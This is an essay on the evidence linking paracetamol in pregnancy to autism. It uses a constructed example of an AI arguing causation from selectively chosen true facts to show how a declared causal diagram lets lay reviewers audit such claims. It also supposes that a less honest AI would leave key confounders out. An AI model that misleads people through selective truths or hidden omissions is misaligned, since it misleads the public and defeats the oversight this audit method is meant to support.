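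Medical bodies disagreed, and the main American and British colleges of obstetricians still recommend paracetamol first for pain and fever in pregnancy, according to *Yet Another Review Clears Acetaminophen of Autism, ADHD Risk*. Most of the newer research supports them. In January 2026, D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues reviewed 43 studies in *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*. They found no association with autism in comparisons of siblings, in the studies least prone to bias, or in all the adjusted studies together, as HealthDay reports in *Systematic Review Shows Acetaminophen in Pregnancy Does Not Increase Risk for Autism* (2026). In June, another sibling study found no link, according to Cunningham (2026) in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*. In a review published that autumn, the associations shrank in the best studies but small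 ones remained in some analyses, according to Dolan (2026) in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*.

### An argument made only of true statements

Suppose an AI system sides against the medical bodies. The argument below is a constructed illustration, which no real system is known to have made, but every statement in it is true:

- In a study of 2.48 million Swedish children, the risk of an autism diagnosis was 1.53% if the mother had taken paracetamol during pregnancy and 1.33% if she had not.
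- Two analyses that pooled earlier studies each found an increase of 19%, and both found stronger associations with longer use.
- Paracetamol crosses the placenta, and in animals it increases signs of chemical stress in the fetal brain.
- A review of 46 studies found that most reported an association with autism, ADHD or related disorders.
- The FDA has started to change the label.

The AI concludes that paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism.

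The Swedish figures come from *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism* (Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2024). A reader who looked up that paper would learn that the association disappeared when the researchers compared siblings, which the AI left out. But the AI could truthfully answer that too, by pointing out that the study recorded paracetamol use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, when about half of pregnant women take it, so the sibling result may be unreliable. Most lay readers wouldn't know how to settle the dispute from there.

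The same kind of argument could also be used to claim that paracetamol prevents autism. In a Danish study of more than 1.5 million children, 1.8% of those exposed to the drug in the womb were later diagnosed with autism, compared with 3% of the others, according to Newsmax's *Study Finds Tylenol in Pregnancy Not Tied to Autism* (2026). The researchers did not conclude from this that the drug prevents autism.

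### The declaration the AI would owe

Under the requirement, the AI would have to submit something like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference in the risk of an autism diagnosis by age 10, among children born in Sweden, if every mother took paracetamol at least once while pregnant, compared with none taking it or any substitute |
| Causal diagram | Paracetamol → Autism; Fever or infection → Paracetamol; Fever or infection → Autism; Pain → Paracetamol; Pain → Autism; Family genetics → Autism |
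| Confounders | Measured: fever or infection, pain. Unmeasured: none |
| Adjustment set | Fever or infection, pain |
| Identification assumptions | Exchangeability, positivity and consistency, given the adjustment set; the records show correctly who took the drug |

The phrase "at least once" in the estimand is too broad, because it groups a woman who took one tablet for a headache with one who took the drug for months. In its letter to doctors, the FDA says the risk may be greatest with long-term use, so an AI making a claim about heavy use should declare that in the estimand and cite only studies of heavy use.

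The answer also depends on what taking paracetamol is compared with. For a woman with a high fever, taking nothing means leaving the fever untreated, which the FDA says can itself put the child at risk. An estimand that compared paracetamol with ibuprofen, or with never having had a fever, would have a different answer.

The entry "Measured" is only partly accurate, because *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* lists infection among the confounders that studies often fail to measure, along with psychiatric illness, smoking and body mass index. An AI that relies on dozens of studies would have to say which of them adjusted for its declared set, because a pooled figure of 19% combines studies that adjusted for different variables.

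### The missing arrow

The diagram has five variables and therefore ten pairs. Six pairs have an arrow, which leaves four claims of no direct effect. Three of these hardly matter. If family genetics made some mothers more prone to pain or infection, or if infection caused pain, adjusting for fever or infection and for pain would still block every back-door path. The fourth is different:

Family genetics ↛ Paracetamol

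If the genes that raise a child's chance of autism also make the mother more likely to take paracetamol, they are a confounder, and the declared adjustment set leaves their path open. The AI's causal reading therefore depends on the arrow from these genes to paracetamol use being absent or too weak to matter.

Some evidence against the AI comes from a paper that reports a link, *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, by Oliveira and colleagues. It describes a study that scored mothers on their genetic tendency to ADHD. Each increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 11% higher odds of taking paracetamol late in pregnancy. The declared diagram implies that genes and paracetamol use are unrelated, so it fails this test.

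The failure does not disprove the claim by itself, but "Unmeasured: none" now needs a defence. The score is for ADHD, and a score for autism might behave differently, although the two conditions share some causes. The genes could also work entirely by making mothers more prone to pain, in which case adjusting for pain would be enough if the researchers had recorded it well. The difference is also small, at 11%.

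### What comparing siblings can settle

Researchers cannot measure everything that runs in a family, so a sibling comparison looks at mothers who took paracetamol in one pregnancy and not in another. *Familial confounding or measurement error?* (Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues, 2024) explains the logic using paracetamol and ADHD. Siblings do not have identical genes, but each has the same chance of inheriting any given gene from their mother, whether or not she took the drug during that pregnancy. The exposed sibling should therefore be at greater risk of ADHD than the other if the drug is responsible, but not if the mother's genes explain the whole association.

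Three rival diagrams make different predictions.

| Diagram | Unrelated children | Siblings, accurate records | Siblings, poor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol → Autism | Association | Association | Weak association or none |
| Paracetamol ← Family genetics → Autism | Association | None | None |
| Paracetamol ← Fever → Autism | Association, unless adjusted for fever | Association, unless adjusted for fever | Weak association or none |

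In the Swedish data, the hazard ratio for autism among siblings was 0.98. A hazard ratio compares rates of diagnosis, and 1 means no difference. For ADHD, the ratio fell from 1.07 among all children to 0.98 among siblings. Heavier use was not associated with more autism either. Compared with unexposed siblings, the ratios were 0.85, 0.96 and 0.88 for low, medium and high use. Ahlqvist and colleagues infer that family background may explain the associations found with other methods.

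Asma Khalil, who co-wrote the January review, attributes the earlier findings to genetic predisposition or to maternal factors such as fever and pain. The sibling results fit genetic predisposition better than fever. A mother can have a fever in one pregnancy and not in the next, so if fever were the real cause, it should have left a difference between siblings unless the analysis adjusted for it.

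They also fit the AI's diagram if the records are poor enough.

### How poor records can hide an effect

Gustavson and colleagues simulated siblings for whom an exposure affected the outcome without any confounding. The sibling comparison estimated the effect correctly when they measured the exposure perfectly. When they added random errors to the measurements, it underestimated the effect, and by more than a comparison of unrelated people did.

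This happens because siblings' exposures tend to be alike. Comparing them removes whatever they have in common but leaves all of the random error. In the simplest case, where the effect is a straight line, let λ be the share of the variation in the records that is real, and ρ the correlation between siblings' recorded exposures. Then:

Share of the true effect that appears among unrelated people = λ

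Share that appears among siblings = (λ − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

If λ is 0.7 and ρ is 0.4, comparisons between unrelated people show 70% of the effect and comparisons between siblings show 50%. If both are 0.6, comparisons between unrelated people show 60% and comparisons between siblings show none. In the first case, about 90% of simulated samples of 2,000 sibling pairs showed statistically significant signs of family confounding (at the 0.05 threshold), although there was no family confounding.

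Prada and colleagues argue that something like this happened in Sweden. Midwives asked pregnant women about their medicines in general but not about paracetamol by name. Three other Swedish studies from the same period found that 56% to 63% of women took it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the mothers took paracetamol and the records caught only 7.5%. Then 46% of the mothers recorded as non-users were really users. Suppose also that the raw Swedish gap, a ratio of 1.15, is entirely due to the drug. The true ratio R would satisfy

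R ÷ (0.54 + 0.46R) = 1.15

which gives 1.32. Now take a mother whose use was recorded in one pregnancy but not in the other. She is evidently willing to take the drug, so she may well have taken it both times. If 80% of these mothers did, the siblings would show a ratio of only 1.32 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.32), or about 1.05. That is roughly 7 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. The Swedish sibling comparison was compatible with anything from 14 fewer to 18 more, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

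The critics' explanation is therefore possible, but it depends on the 80%, an invented figure. If the figure were 46%, as among mothers generally, the siblings would show about 20 extra diagnoses per 10,000, just outside the Swedish range. The calculation also assumes that women whose use went unrecorded took as much as those whose use was recorded. If midwives mostly heard about heavy use, the unrecorded users took less, and the incomplete records would obscure less of any effect.

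Prada and colleagues have other objections to sibling studies:

- Only families in which the siblings differ provide information, so samples shrink. One Norwegian study of ADHD had just 34 such pairs for long-term use and found no effect. An earlier one from the same cohort had 134 pairs and did find poorer development in the exposed siblings, though it did not measure autism diagnoses.
- A confounder that siblings do not share, such as an infection in one pregnancy, biases a sibling comparison more than an ordinary one.
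- Siblings may share some of the biological steps by which the drug acts, and comparing them could then remove part of a real effect.

Researchers can sometimes test whether poor measurement explains why an association weakens among siblings. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* studied another suspected cause of autism and also found a weaker association among siblings. This happened both in Sweden, where clinics weigh women at their first visit, and in Denmark, where women report their own weight, so inaccurate reporting is unlikely to be the reason. The equivalent test for paracetamol would be a large sibling study that measured the drug in blood or in the newborn's first stool. Existing studies that measure the drug this way tend to find stronger associations, but they are small and mostly compare unrelated children.

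Family genetics seems the better explanation on present evidence. The genetic scores give it some direct support, and it does not depend on the records being flawed in a particular way. The drug could still have a small effect.

### The audit, step by step

A reviewer with no medical or statistical training could go through the AI's declaration in this order.

| Step | Result | Who can settle it |
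|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the cited facts | True, with a relevant finding left out | Layperson |
| 2. Compare the estimand with the headline | "At least once" does not match evidence about long-term use | Layperson |
| 3. Ask why pregnant women take the drug | Fever and pain, both declared | Layperson |
| 4. Find the missing arrows that would change the adjustment set | Only the one from family genetics to paracetamol | Software |
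| 5. Compare the cited studies' adjustments with the declared set | Some adjusted for possible mediators | Layperson or software, then an expert |
| 6. Look for evidence about the missing arrow | A genetic score for ADHD predicts use | Layperson to find it, expert to interpret it |
| 7. Compare the rival diagrams' predictions with the sibling results | They fit family genetics, or the drug with poor records | Layperson |
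| 8. Decide whether poor records could hide the effect | Unresolved | Expert, and probably new data |
| 9. Ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be | An E-value of 1.67 | Software for the number, expert for its meaning |

Looking up facts is tedious, but anyone can do it, and it catches more errors than one might expect. The summary of the review by Prada and colleagues lists 27 studies with positive results, 9 with none and 4 with negative ones, which adds up to 40. The body of the paper lists 46, with 25 positive, 7 null, 5 negative and 9 mixed. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a narrative review that defends the drug, also contains an error. It gives the Swedish sibling ratio for ADHD as 1.03, but the original paper has 0.98. Neither error changes the conclusion much.

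Another numerical error may be more serious. Oliveira and colleagues found 18% higher odds of autism after exposure. In *Comments on*, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) attribute that result to a single estimate copied incorrectly from one study. Oliveira and colleagues have published a reply. A layperson could compare the disputed number with the original study, but would probably need help to tell which of the study's several estimates belonged in the analysis.

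The fifth step depends on the order of events. Prada and colleagues count adjustment for birth weight and length of pregnancy among the strengths of the studies they reviewed. Both come after the mother takes the drug, so they could be mediators. Prada and colleagues acknowledge this for birth weight and premature birth, but leave the question for later research. Someone drawing a diagram can't leave it for later, because they have to choose the arrow's direction before they can work out which variables to adjust for. An expert would then have to say whether the drug affects birth weight.

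A reviewer who reached the seventh step might also understand why the reviews contradict each other. Prada and colleagues report that better studies were more likely to find an association, while Dolan's headline finding is the reverse. Much of this disagreement comes from what each review counts as a good study. For the Swedish data, Prada and colleagues gave the comparison of unrelated children the best possible score for handling confounding, and the sibling comparison the second worst. Those scores make sense if the main danger is something siblings don't share, but they should be reversed if the danger is family genetics. A seemingly technical quality rating therefore depends on the same missing arrow.

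A layperson might also notice the review's disclosure that one of its four authors, Andrea Baccarelli, was an expert witness for families suing over the drug. His role is a good reason to check the review carefully, but it isn't evidence about the direction of any arrow in the diagram.

The last step is to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the pooled increase of 19%. A confounder linked equally strongly to paracetamol and autism could explain it if each link had a ratio of 1.67. Prada and colleagues say they did not do this calculation and call that a limitation of their review. A geneticist would need to judge whether family genetics is linked that strongly to both.

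### What the declaration added

Without the declaration, the reviewer had to weigh a list of true statements against the authority of medical bodies. With it, the reviewer can ask the AI what evidence shows that the genes linked to autism do not also affect who takes paracetamol. The AI can't answer by repeating that dozens of studies found an association, since both diagrams predict one. It would have to produce evidence about the arrow or admit to an unmeasured confounder.

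The AI could still argue that the Swedish records were poor. Poor records can explain why the sibling comparison showed no effect, but they are not evidence that an effect exists. The AI could then defend, at most, the claim that a small effect is possible and the sibling studies may have missed it, which is much weaker than its original claim that paracetamol causes autism.

Steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 still need an expert's judgment, but only on narrow points, so the reviewer did not have to decide whether to trust the experts in general. The AI and its critics could agree beforehand on what evidence would count for each point. A reviewer could put some of the questions to a geneticist and a specialist in medical records who have no opinion about autism.

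This worked partly because the AI cooperated by drawing family genetics in its diagram and connecting it to autism, which made the missing arrow easy to find. A less honest system would have left genetics out. Someone would probably have caught that omission in this dispute, because Ahlqvist and colleagues name family confounding in the conclusion of the paper the AI cites. For a less studied drug, an opponent or a second AI would have had to identify the missing factor.

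The medical bodies' side would also have to declare its causal diagram. "No link" is a causal claim if it means that the drug does no harm, and the sibling studies support it only if the records were good enough and nothing important differed between the pregnancies. The Swedish result is compatible with up to 18 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. An AI defending the consensus should say so, and also say what a pregnant woman with a fever would do instead of taking paracetamol. The alternative matters because prescriptions of the drug to pregnant women in emergency rooms fell significantly after the government's announcement, according to HealthDay's *TikTok Flooded With Misinformation After FDA Linked Painkiller With Autism* (2026).
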